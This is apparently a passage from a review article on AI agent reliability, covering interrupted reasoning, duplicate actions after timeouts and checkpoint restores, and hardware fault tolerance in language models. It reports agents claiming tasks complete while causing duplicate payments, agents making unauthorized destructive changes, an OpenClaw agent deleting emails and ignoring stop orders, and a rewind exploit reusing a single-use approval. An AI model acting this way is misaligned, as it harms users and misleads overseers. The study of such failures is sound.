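Preparing for interruptions therefore didn't make the model worse when it wasn't interrupted. A version whose reasoning was rewarded only at the last cut improved on ordinary training by 1.9 points, most of the full method's 3.0-point gain. That version still practised writing answers from unfinished reasoning, which may be a large part of what a model needs to learn.

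*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) criticises the method for training the reasoning and the answer-writing separately, because what the model learns from writing answers then can't improve its reasoning. A maths answer is either right or wrong, but success may look different in other tasks. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) also cuts reasoning short on planning tasks, such as arranging a trip, and scores a plan by the share of requirements it meets, so an unfinished plan can earn partial credit.

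Qi and colleagues' method prepares a model to stop, but not to take in a correction and continue. To teach a model to do that, Wu and colleagues suggest training it on simulated interruptions of all three kinds, rewarding correct answers and penalizing leakage, panic and self-doubt. The penalty for self-doubt would need to be set carefully, because a model that never questioned an interruption would also accept false ones.

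## What happens when an agent is stopped halfway through a task?

A model stopped in the middle of its reasoning leaves only text behind, but an agent stopped halfway through a task may already have made some of its changes to the outside world, such as sending an email or charging a card. When it continues, it often can't tell which of its actions took effect, so it may repeat one or leave one out. The best agents avoid most of these mistakes when they can check what happened. Otherwise, the service the agent is using has to prevent them.

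### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $40, and the agent's software reports a timeout after 30 seconds without a reply. The network may have lost the request, so that the customer has paid nothing, or it may have lost the reply after the service charged the card. The agent sees the same timeout either way. If it sends the request again, the customer may pay $80, and if it doesn't, the customer may pay nothing.

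Engineers had a remedy for this long before language models existed. The sender attaches an idempotency key, which identifies the payment, to the request, and the service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of making the payment again.

| | Without a key | With a key |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Service charges $40, network loses the reply | Service charges $40 and stores the key, network loses the reply |
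| Second request | Service charges another $40 | Service finds the key and returns the first result |
| Customer pays | $80 | $40 |

If the first request never arrived, the second one charges $40 in both columns, so retrying with a key is always safe. But the retry has to use the same key, because a request with a new key looks like a new payment.

### How often do agents repeat an action?

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured this with LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for jobs such as billing, email and releasing software. Li made chosen requests go wrong in twelve ways, and a ledger recorded every action that took effect. Nine models, all available in September 2026, made 25,930 attempts at tasks such as billing several customers and then notifying the finance team. In nearly all of these attempts, the models were told to perform every action exactly once.

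The table gives the share of attempts that caused a duplicate. It leaves out the ninth model, GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the test.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service acted, but the reply never arrived | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Service acted, but reported a server error | Error | 8% | 47% |
| Request was still in progress, and took effect after 90 seconds | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
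| Network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The strongest models handled a lost reply well because they looked up the record before retrying. When the first request was still in progress, the same check found nothing, so they sent a second request and both took effect. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose records take a while to update, and they waited for the documented update time, but they counted it from the timeout, when the request hadn't finished.

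When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees no error and has no reason to check. Only a key that the agent attached to the request in advance can prevent it from being carried out twice.

This type of mistake is easy to foresee, but the agents' own reports were little help in finding individual cases. In 90% of the attempts that caused a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

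Ordinary users may see more duplicates than the table shows. When Li removed the instruction to perform each action exactly once, the duplicate rate on failures that a check could resolve rose from 29% to 51% in the weaker models and from 4% to 7% in the strongest. Many programs also resend failed requests automatically, without informing the model. With these retries, the share of attempts that did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because every lost reply led to a duplicate before the model could check. Apart from these retries, the choice of agent software made little difference, and three commercial or widely used agent programs caused duplicates about as often as a minimal one running the same models.

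### Why checking can't always work

Li also proved that checking has a limit. Suppose the service doesn't accept keys, and the agent doesn't know how long a request can stay in progress. Then no agent that relies only on what it observes can be sure both of finishing the task and of never repeating the action. The proof goes like this:

1. Consider two cases. In the first, the network has lost the request and nothing will ever come of it. In the second, the request is only delayed and will still take effect.
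2. The agent sees a timeout in both cases. Until the delayed request takes effect, every check also gives the same result in both.
3. In the first case, the agent can finish the task only by sending the request again. Suppose it always does so within ten minutes.
4. Suppose the delay in the second case is longer than ten minutes. The agent has then seen exactly what it would have seen in the first case, so it sends the request again here too.
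5. The delayed request finally takes effect, and the action has happened twice.

The models couldn't tell whether the service had acted before it timed out. In matched tests that differed only in this respect, a model's first step after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% for two runs of an identical test.

The proof leaves some ways out. If the service guarantees that no request stays in progress for longer than a time Δ, and its records take at most λ to update, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. With LIMBO's fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before the check gave 99% success. But few real services document such a limit. Li therefore also tried delays that varied between 40 seconds and two hours:

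| Method | Attempts with every action done exactly once | Average time (simulated minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 |
| Every service accepts keys | 92% | 0.9 |

Across the main types of failure, making keys available for every action that needed one cut the duplicate rate of four models from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of attempts without being told to. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second try, for example by adding "retry1". The software around the model could prevent both mistakes by creating one key for each intended action and attaching it every time.

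An agent can also stop and ask a person. This worked well in LIMBO, partly because the simulated operator could always look up the truth. When the strongest models had no way to check an action, they asked for help in 87% of cases and duplicated only 13% of the actions. They duplicated actions more often, 28–31% of the time, when they could check them but the actions had no key or other protection against repetition, because the agents trusted the incomplete check.

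Extra safety software had the same effect on one strong model, GPT-6 Sol. Li added a program with a notice that it would check any repeated request before allowing it, but the check couldn't detect requests still in progress either. When there were such requests, the model asked for help in 3% of attempts, down from 12% without the program, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

### When the agent's own code fails halfway

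Li caused LIMBO's failures deliberately, whereas *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied failures that arose naturally in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps where agents write and run blocks of code. One block might add a product to a shopping cart, create an address and place an order. An ordinary bug in the agent's code, without any crash or network fault, can make the order fail after the block has already changed the cart and created the address. The agent then gets an error message, rewrites the block and runs it again.

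In recordings of 13,988 runs, Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 failed blocks that had tried to change something before the line that failed. In 71% of these cases, the agent issued the same changes again. Repeating a change isn't always harmful, since setting an address to the same value a second time does nothing. To measure the harm, they replayed a sample of 200 failures and compared the apps' databases before the block, after it and at the end of the run.

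According to the databases, 145 of the blocks had partly taken effect, and the researchers could judge what followed in 143 of them. In 30 of those 143 (21%), the agent went on to make a change that the task didn't allow, and the damage was still there at the end. The agent duplicated something in 20 cases, destroyed something that had existed before in four, for instance by emptying the user's cart, and made a wrong new change in six, such as ordering the wrong product. Idempotency keys offer little protection against the last two kinds of error, a third of the total, because they don't involve repeating an earlier action.

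Models released before 2025 produced about three quarters of the failures in the collection but only half of those in the sample. Correcting for this raises the estimated rate of harm from 21% to 24.6%, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%. The corrected figure describes the collection accurately but is a poor guide to current agents. Harm followed 29.5% of the confirmed cases from older models and 14.6% of those from newer ones, and 77 of the 82 newer cases came from one small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Only nine of the 200 sampled failures involved models from 2026, and nearly all the confirmed cases concerned a single shopping app. Some of the harm may also be unrelated to the interruption, because an agent may order the wrong product even when none of its code has failed.

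Keys worked much less well here than in LIMBO. In a small trial, gpt-oss-20b continued from 17 of the failures, and the software returned a stored result whenever the model reused a key. Harm followed in five cases, compared with six without this protection. The model kept inventing new keys for the same operation. Agents in LIMBO usually had to repeat one request, whereas gpt-oss-20b, a much weaker model, had to recognize an old operation inside code it was rewriting. Trofimov and Novikov cite another study with the same problem, in which agents changed their keys in 29 of 66 recoveries after a crash.

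The software could instead work out the identifier from the request's content, treating two identical requests as one. This would have matched every harmful action to an earlier one in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 of the confirmed cases, it would also have matched actions that the task required. An agent that has emptied a cart, for example, may need to add the same product again for the next order.

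### Restoring an agent from a checkpoint

After a crash, the software running an agent may restore it from a checkpoint, as engineers do with training runs. But the checkpoint holds only the agent's conversation and perhaps some files, so restoring it can't undo a payment that the bank has already recorded.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that has to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank transfers the money. Then the agent crashes, and its software restores a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent now has no record of having paid, so it sends the request again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a new payment, and Bob gets $1,000 in total.

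Banks and other services can recognize a repeated request only if the sender repeats it exactly. An ordinary program can do that, but a language model generates the request from scratch each time and may produce a different reference, wording or action, even at temperature zero.

Zheng's group tested this with a simulated bank and the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten runs without a restore. The test was small and placed the checkpoint where it would do the most harm, so it shows how double payment can happen but not how often it does. If the software created the reference number itself and saved it in the checkpoint, the restored agent could send the same number again. The paper also proposes a more general remedy, which Zheng's group had not yet built: the software would log every irreversible action, and a second model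 would compare new requests with the log.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager issues a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to when it still had the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. In tests, this worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

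In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, and no two resumed interrupted tasks in the same way. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run won't repeat completed work, but in Khan's tests it did. LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers that some steps will run again. LangGraph didn't repeat completed work after a planned pause, but did after a crash. Moving an agent from one framework to another can therefore cause duplicate emails or payments without any error message. Khan also had several processes resume from the same human approval at once, and nearly all of them carried out the approved action.

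Restoring an agent perfectly to an earlier state helps only if the agent then does something different. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 35 of the runs, restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

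It's also hard to know which checkpoint to restore. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through a run and became visible after another 67% of the run, so a recent checkpoint would often have contained it. In one run, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring an earlier checkpoint could have ended the waiting, but it wouldn't have undone the name change.

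### When the user changes the task

Users also interrupt agents to change what they asked for. *When Users Change Their Mind* tests this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. The user's first request lacks a detail, gets one wrong or includes one too many. A later message adds, corrects or withdraws that detail. By default, it arrives after 60% of the actions the agent needed for the first request. The websites don't reset, so the agent's earlier changes stay in place.

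The study tested six models from 2025. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, completed just over half of the tasks when a detail was added or corrected partway through. The weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed about 23% when a detail was added. Most of the failures may have happened because the tasks were hard. The study compares these agents with agents that never got the second message, but it would be fairer to compare them with agents that had the full request from the start.

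There is some evidence that several changes are harder to handle than one. When the necessary information arrived in three messages, Opus completed 42% of the tasks, though the first requests were also different. DeepSeek-V3.1 did no better with three messages than with two, even though the third contained information it needed.

An agent can acknowledge a change to its task and still fail. In one example, a user asks whether it's quicker to walk or drive to a university. The agent enters a starting point on the map site and requests a route, and then the user adds that the trip starts from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent accepts the message but leaves the old starting point in the form, so it reports times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changes the form and requests the route again. Reasoning models that fail after a correction often doubt it, but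 this agent accepted the correction without redoing the work that depended on the old request.

Changes of this kind rarely made an agent fail a task that it would otherwise have completed. After an added detail, each model failed between one and five tasks that it had passed without the extra message. When an agent succeeded both with and without the message, it usually needed about the same number of actions, so it was probably reusing its earlier work instead of starting again.

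### When an agent loses an instruction

An agent can lose part of its record of a task without stopping. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the agent's software usually replaces older messages with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent continues without it, and the shortened text may not show that anything is missing.

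This may have happened to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, in February 2026. Yue used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort email, and it had worked well on a small practice inbox for weeks. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent was already archiving mail from other accounts when Yue asked it to check her personal inbox too. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails. Yue ordered it to stop twice, but it didn't, so she ran to the computer to shut it down.

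Reports of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them.

The cause is also uncertain. In posts that Windows Central quotes, Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the original instruction. This inference is plausible, but Yue also said she had tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files and might have missed one.

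Two other details don't fit the compaction theory well. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent later told Yue that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence against the theory, because Yue's question had just repeated the instruction. The agent also ignored orders to stop, which is harder to explain because compaction mainly affects older messages and these had just arrived.

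Agents also exceed their instructions when those instructions are intact. SmarterArticles describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which four recent models went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers chose situations likely to make agents overstep, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower, but Yue's agent could have misbehaved even if it still had the instruction. If compaction was the cause, the weeks of successful tests were falsely reassuring, because the practice inbox was too small to trigger it.

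The Claude Code bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning is a clearer case of memory loss, because Anthropic found the cause.

Controlled experiments show that the effect of a missing record depends on the model. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave 13 open models a failed tool call, after which the model had to try again, correct the call, or stop and tell the user. In two versions of the test, the researchers added a note describing the failure and the right next step. They deleted the failed call from the history in one version and kept it in the other. Deleting it caused what they call a "severe stopping failure" in Llama models, and keeping it prevented this. Averaged over all the models, however, keeping the record worked about as well as deleting it.

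A record can also do harm if it no longer matches the outside world. Trofimov and Novikov describe a November 2026 experiment that paused AppWorld agents just after an action. The researchers varied whether the agent's history contained a confirmation and whether the action had really taken effect. The confirmation made agents more likely to complete the task if the action had taken effect, and less likely if it hadn't.

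## How can faults be detected and corrected before they change behaviour?

Most methods compute or store something twice and compare the two versions, or check each number against a known limit. They catch most of the hardware faults that would change a model's answer, and several slow the model by only a few percent. None reliably catches a mistake that the undamaged model would also make.

### Voting

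In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine when any part of it can fail. In his model, each component fails with some constant probability (Gács, 1986). According to *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018), his answer was that the designer can drive the probability of error towards zero by adding enough redundancy.

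A simple form of redundancy is to run three copies of a part and take a majority vote. If each copy is right with probability p, all three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three could be the wrong one. The vote is therefore right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If a system takes the majority vote of three parts that fail independently, parts that each work 90% of the time give a system that works 97.2% of the time, and parts that work 99% of the time give 99.97%. But parts that work only 40% of the time give 35.2%, so voting makes the system less reliable than a single part. The component that counts the votes can fail too. If it reverses the result 1% of the time, the 97.2% system works only 96.3% of the time.

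The formula also assumes that the copies fail independently, but a single event, such as a power cut, can make all three fail at once. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If each part works 90% of the time and half of its failures are of this kind, all three fail together 5% of the time, and the vote fails about 5.8% of the time instead of 2.8%. Adding more copies can't bring the vote's failure rate below 5%.

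### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, which software engineers proposed in 1978, several people write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them produce. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

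Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities the same specification for software that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

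Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, the chance of seeing even one such input in a million would have been less than one in ten billion. They probably failed together because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. The students gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which parts they had found hardest.

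Voting may still have helped, since most failures don't involve a majority of the versions. But an engineer can't calculate how much it helps by multiplying the separate failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that measuring the rate of joint failures directly is impractical where it matters most. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, a tester would need about three billion runs without a joint failure.

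Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying the method again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce. The method's value now depends partly on whether language models make different mistakes from one another.

### Language models share mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

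Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but buying from different companies doesn't reliably prevent shared mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, since good models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong.

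*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions about future events. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. If the three make errors of similar size, averaging their forecasts would shrink the typical error by about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were unrelated. Some of the correlation comes from events that surprise everyone, which produce the same error in every sensible forecast, rather than from flaws in the models, but averaging helps equally little in either case.

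Voting among three copies of one model can remove errors that occur only on some runs, and running the copies on separate processors protects against a fault in one processor. But if the model learned something false in training, all three copies will probably repeat it because they have the same weights, so the vote would miss it. Running three copies also takes three times as much computing as running one.

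Voting on text has a further difficulty, because healthy copies can word the same answer differently after tiny rounding differences. In an earlier experiment, programs had seemed to disagree only because they did their arithmetic in a different order, so Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision. No equally simple function can decide whether two paragraphs mean the same thing.

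### Doing the work twice

If two runs of the same computation disagree, at least one is wrong, but the system can't tell which, so it has to repeat the work. SpareTrain runs every operation in training twice. Park and colleagues report that this adds 3–14% overhead, because the system uses idle GPU time and the activations that training computes twice anyway. If a defective chip makes the same error both times, the results will match and the check will miss it.

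Huang and colleagues, who compared bit flips in Phi and other models, tried checking only the first token of a reply. The model reads the prompt once, produces the first token twice from the saved results, and starts again if the two differ. This caught 82% of the harmful faults that occurred while the model was reading the prompt or producing the first token, and made users wait 3.4% longer for that token. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the saved results. Both attempts used those results and produced the same wrong token, a small example of common-cause failure.

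### Checksums

The checksums that AEGIS uses during training also work in a finished model. Suppose a layer has the weights (1, 2) in its first row and (3, 4) in its second. For the input (5, 6), its outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Multiplying the column sums of the weights, 4 and 6, by the input gives the same total, 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If a bit flip turns 39 into 47, the outputs add up to 64 instead of 56, and the check detects the error.

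The difference of 8 gives the size of the error but not which output is wrong. A second checksum that counts the second row twice can locate the error. The column sums are then 7 and 10, which give 7 × 5 + 10 × 6 = 95, the same as 17 + 2 × 39. With the wrong output, the total is 17 + 2 × 47 = 111, which is 16 too high. This is twice the first difference, so the error is in the second row, and subtracting 8 restores the 39.

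For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, one checksum adds 4,096 multiplications to the roughly 16.8 million already needed. The total overhead is higher because the hardware also has to add up the outputs and compare the totals. In attention, both matrices depend on the input, so the software can't compute the column sums in advance. *FT-Transformer* (2025) protects attention with checksums at an average overhead of 13.9%.

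A checksum catches a damaged weight only if the software computed the column sums before the damage. If the weight 4 has become 5, the outputs are 17 and 45, which add up to 62. The earlier column sums still give 56, so the mismatch reveals the error, but sums computed after the damage would also give 62. The check also misses a wrong input. If an earlier layer sends 7 instead of 6, the outputs are 19 and 43, which add up to 62, and the column sums give 62 as well.

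### Protecting only what matters

Since most errors are harmless, correcting all of them wastes time and energy. Huang and colleagues applied checksums only to the parts of a model that don't expand a token's list of numbers, because those parts are more sensitive to faults. The checksums covered about 31% of the multiplication work and prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss in four tests.

*ReaLM* protects a chip that runs at a reduced voltage, which saves energy but causes more errors. Its circuit uses checksums to estimate how many errors are large enough to matter, and repeats the calculation only if there are too many. In one attention component of a model with 1.3 billion weights, this cut the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29 and used 23% less energy than earlier methods. The extra circuits take up 1.42% of the chip's area and use 1.79% of its power, according to the design software.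 In the parts of the models that tolerate the fewest errors, the energy saving was only 2–3%.

*ReaLM* sets its thresholds to allow a perplexity increase of 0.3 or an accuracy loss of 0.5%. Both figures are averages, so individual answers can still change, as they do under compression.

Some devices face far more faults than a data centre does. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one satellite can have 16 million bit flips a day. Nvidia's Orin, a chip for vehicles and robots, has only 5–6 megabytes of memory that is guaranteed free of flips. Passing a whole model through that memory piece by piece made the model more than 1,000 times slower.

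SAVE therefore sorts the bits of each number into three groups. Some bits can flip without affecting the result. Flipping others would push the number outside its possible range, which a quick check can detect. For example, if a function always gives results between 0 and 1, a minus sign must be an error. Flips in the remaining bits could corrupt the answer undetected, so SAVE gives numbers with many such bits priority in the safe memory. It also compares the weights with a copy in the main processor's memory and, after an error, restarts from the affected layer. In tests on vision, robotics and decision-making models, SAVE preserved accuracy despite about 4,000 flips and slowed the models by less than 9%.

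### Limits on activations

Some faults are harmful mainly because they make a number enormous. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes Ranger, a method that caps such numbers. Before deployment, Ranger runs training data through the network and records the largest activation in each protected layer as that layer's limit. After deployment, it reduces any larger activation to the limit. If the limit is 10 and a bit flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, the next layer receives 10. That value is still wrong, but the network can usually tolerate an error of that size.

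In one test, a fault changed a self-driving car's steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. With Ranger, the angle was 156.91°. Across the image classifiers tested, Ranger reduced the share of faults that changed the result from 14.92% to 0.44%, with an average slowdown of about 0.5%. Ranger doesn't need to repeat any computation, which matters in a car that may have only 33 milliseconds to process each camera image. It rarely interferes with networks that have no faults. In one classifier, only 5 of 50,000 new images produced values above the limits.

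Ranger works much less well on language models. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that it left many harmful faults uncorrected because it doesn't cover the most sensitive layers. Finding the limits could also take up to 217 hours of GPU time. Limits taken from the wrong kind of text made 1–2% of previously correct answers wrong even when no fault occurred.

FT2 instead sets new limits for each request. It records the range of activations in the sensitive layers while the model produces the first token, doubles that range, and applies it to all later tokens. Without the doubling, the limits cut off so many normal values that the protected model did worse than the unprotected one. Language models need some very large activations, such as those from super weights, so FT2 reduces an excessive value to the limit rather than to zero.

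Sun, Zhu and colleagues report that FT2 cut silent corruptions by 92.92% on average, with an average slowdown of 3.42% and a worst case of 8.91%. The detailed results support the first figure. In OPT-6.7B, for example, the share of single-bit flips that led to a wrong answer fell from 2.62% to 0.12%, and the share for flips in the exponent fell from 8.56% to 0.41%. Across all tests, about 0.25% of faults still caused a wrong answer. The tests covered only faults in calculation and fairly short answers of 60 or 180 tokens.

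FT2 has no limits to apply during the first token, so at that stage it can correct only results that aren't numbers. This hardly mattered in its tests, partly because the first token was often an unimportant word such as "the". But in Huang and colleagues' yes/no questions, the first token was the answer, and faults there did the most harm. Producing that token twice and then applying FT2 would protect against more faults than either method alone, though FT2 would still miss a wrong number of ordinary size.

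### Finding and repairing damaged weights

A damaged weight can affect every later request, so it's worth testing the model itself from time to time. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives the model a fixed test prompt and compares the resulting numbers in its last layer with a copy stored when the model was undamaged. By default, this check runs after the model generates each reply and before the user sees the reply.

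The LM-Fix paper reports tests of 500,000 random single-bit flips, made one at a time, in each of ten models. With a 200-token test prompt, LM-Fix found 91.1–99.8% of the flips, depending on the model, and slowed the models by 1.0–7.7%. The abstract's figure of "more than 94%" is roughly the average, and five of the ten models fell below it. With a one-token prompt, LM-Fix found less than half of the flips in every model. With a 1,000-token prompt, it found at least 96.8% but slowed one model by 29%. Most of the flips it missed were in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity.

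LM-Fix can also repair weights without reloading the model. It finds the damaged layer, then the rows and columns whose outputs have changed, and solves equations for the original weights. In the checksum example, suppose the second weight in the row (3, 4) is damaged. If the system has stored the correct output of 39 for the input (5, 6), it can solve 3 × 5 + 6w = 39 and recover w = 4. With enough stored outputs, LM-Fix can restore up to 50 weights per layer. This method needs extra memory equal to 1.9–5% of the model's size and is more than 100 times as fast as reloading the whole model.

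Tahmasivand and colleagues say that LM-Fix also handles errors in arithmetic, but it can only detect those that persist or recur when the test runs. If a cosmic ray corrupts one activation during a reply, the weights stay intact and the next test will pass. The test also relies on an exact comparison, so the operator must run it the same way each time, or ordinary rounding differences could cause false alarms.

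### Training a model to tolerate faults

Developers can also try to make the model itself more tolerant of faults. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, should make a network rely less on any one unit, but it may not help much against bit flips that produce enormous numbers. To test whether dropout helps language models, researchers could train the same model with and without it and count the critical neurons in each.

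Fault-aware training exposes the network to faults. Chen, Tan and colleagues combined this general kind of fine-tuning with protection for the exponent bits in a defence called FlipGuard. Compared with unprotected models, it reduced the loss of accuracy from bit flips by 9.27 points in BERT and improved perplexity by 36.35 points in GPT-2. These figures are for the two defences together, so much of the benefit may come from protecting the exponent. Both models are small and old, and *ReaLM* rejects retraining for large language models because of the computing it would take.

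A less demanding option is to put more worked examples in the prompt. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of examples from zero to ten, Phi's accuracy on science questions with a fault at the first token rose from 78.5% to 81.8%, while its accuracy without faults stayed fairly stable. Too many examples can make answers worse, and the best number depends on the task.

### What each method catches and costs

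| Method | Catches | Misses | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies and a vote | Faults in one copy | Faults that the copies share | About three times the computing |
| Checksums on attention (FT-Transformer) | Errors in protected calculations | Wrong inputs, very small errors | 13.9% more time |
| Selective checksums (ReaLM) | Calculation errors likely to matter | Errors below its thresholds, memory faults | 1.42% of chip area, 1.79% of power |
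| Activation limits (FT2) | Very large values | Wrong values of normal size | 3.42% more time |
| Safe memory and range checks (SAVE) | Most harmful flips in memory | Flips it treats as harmless | Under 9% more time |
| Test prompt (LM-Fix) | Lasting damage to weights | Brief faults, some low-order bits | 1.0–7.7% more time |

The overheads were measured on different models and hardware, so small differences between them mean little. The faults each method misses matter more. A data centre with error-correcting memory might reasonably choose FT2 for calculation errors and LM-Fix for damaged weights, since each covers faults the other misses. A satellite without such memory has more need of a method like SAVE.

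### A wrong answer computed correctly

All these methods treat the undamaged model's result as correct. If the model has learned a false date, it can produce that date with every multiplication right, every activation within its limits, and weights that exactly match their stored copy. Phi-3.5-mini got 16% of the yes/no questions wrong without any fault, and perfect protection against bit flips would not correct any of those mistakes.

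Checksums miss many faults outside the hardware. When a bug made Claude Code keep deleting its record of earlier reasoning, a checksum would have found nothing wrong, because the processors were running the program correctly.

Tahmasivand and colleagues also suggest checking the model's behaviour, though they haven't tested this yet. An operator could ask the same question several times or in different words, check units and arithmetic, watch for unusual changes in the model's confidence, and regularly include questions with known answers. A model that is consistently and confidently wrong would pass several of these checks.

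A second model is not a fully independent check on the first model's answer. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It also marked right answers wrong on questions that it had got wrong.

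## Should a damaged system stop or keep running?

A damaged system should stop if stopping is safe. Otherwise it has to keep running well enough to reach a state where it can stop safely. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it goes to a safe state after a fault, and fail-operational if it keeps working, perhaps at reduced ability.

A damaged chatbot can usually stop safely, because an error message rarely hurts anyone. An aircraft's control system has to keep running until the aircraft lands, which may take hours. A car can stop within seconds, but it may have to drive a little further first to avoid stopping somewhere dangerous, such as a level crossing. Stopping an AI agent halfway through a task can also do harm, for example if a customer has paid for an order that nobody then sends.

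Cruise, which used to run driverless taxis in San Francisco, graded its cars' faults by how much driving ability remained. Cruise (2024) published the scale in a filing to its regulator:

| State | What the car has lost | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing important | Works until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Part of a safety system, tolerably | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if needed, and returns for repair |
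| 3 | Some driving performance | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The more capability a self-driving car has lost, the simpler its response is. It can stop in its lane with almost no information about its surroundings, but that leaves it in traffic. Pulling over is better for other road users, provided the car can still detect what is around it.

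### A simple controller behind a complex one

A design called Simplex pairs a complex controller with a much simpler one that engineers can verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues introduced it in the 1990s, and Sha explained the reasoning behind it in a 2001 paper. Sha's student Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

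In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts a list correctly, and they also have a fast program that they can't verify. They run the fast one first but allow it only to rearrange items, then check that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, however faulty the fast program is.

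Controlling a machine is harder, because there is often no way to check whether a steering command is right. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the system carries out the command. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

The takeover has to happen while recovery is still possible. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, compares switching at the safety limit to braking just before a car hits a wall. At speed v, with brakes that slow the car by a, the stopping distance is

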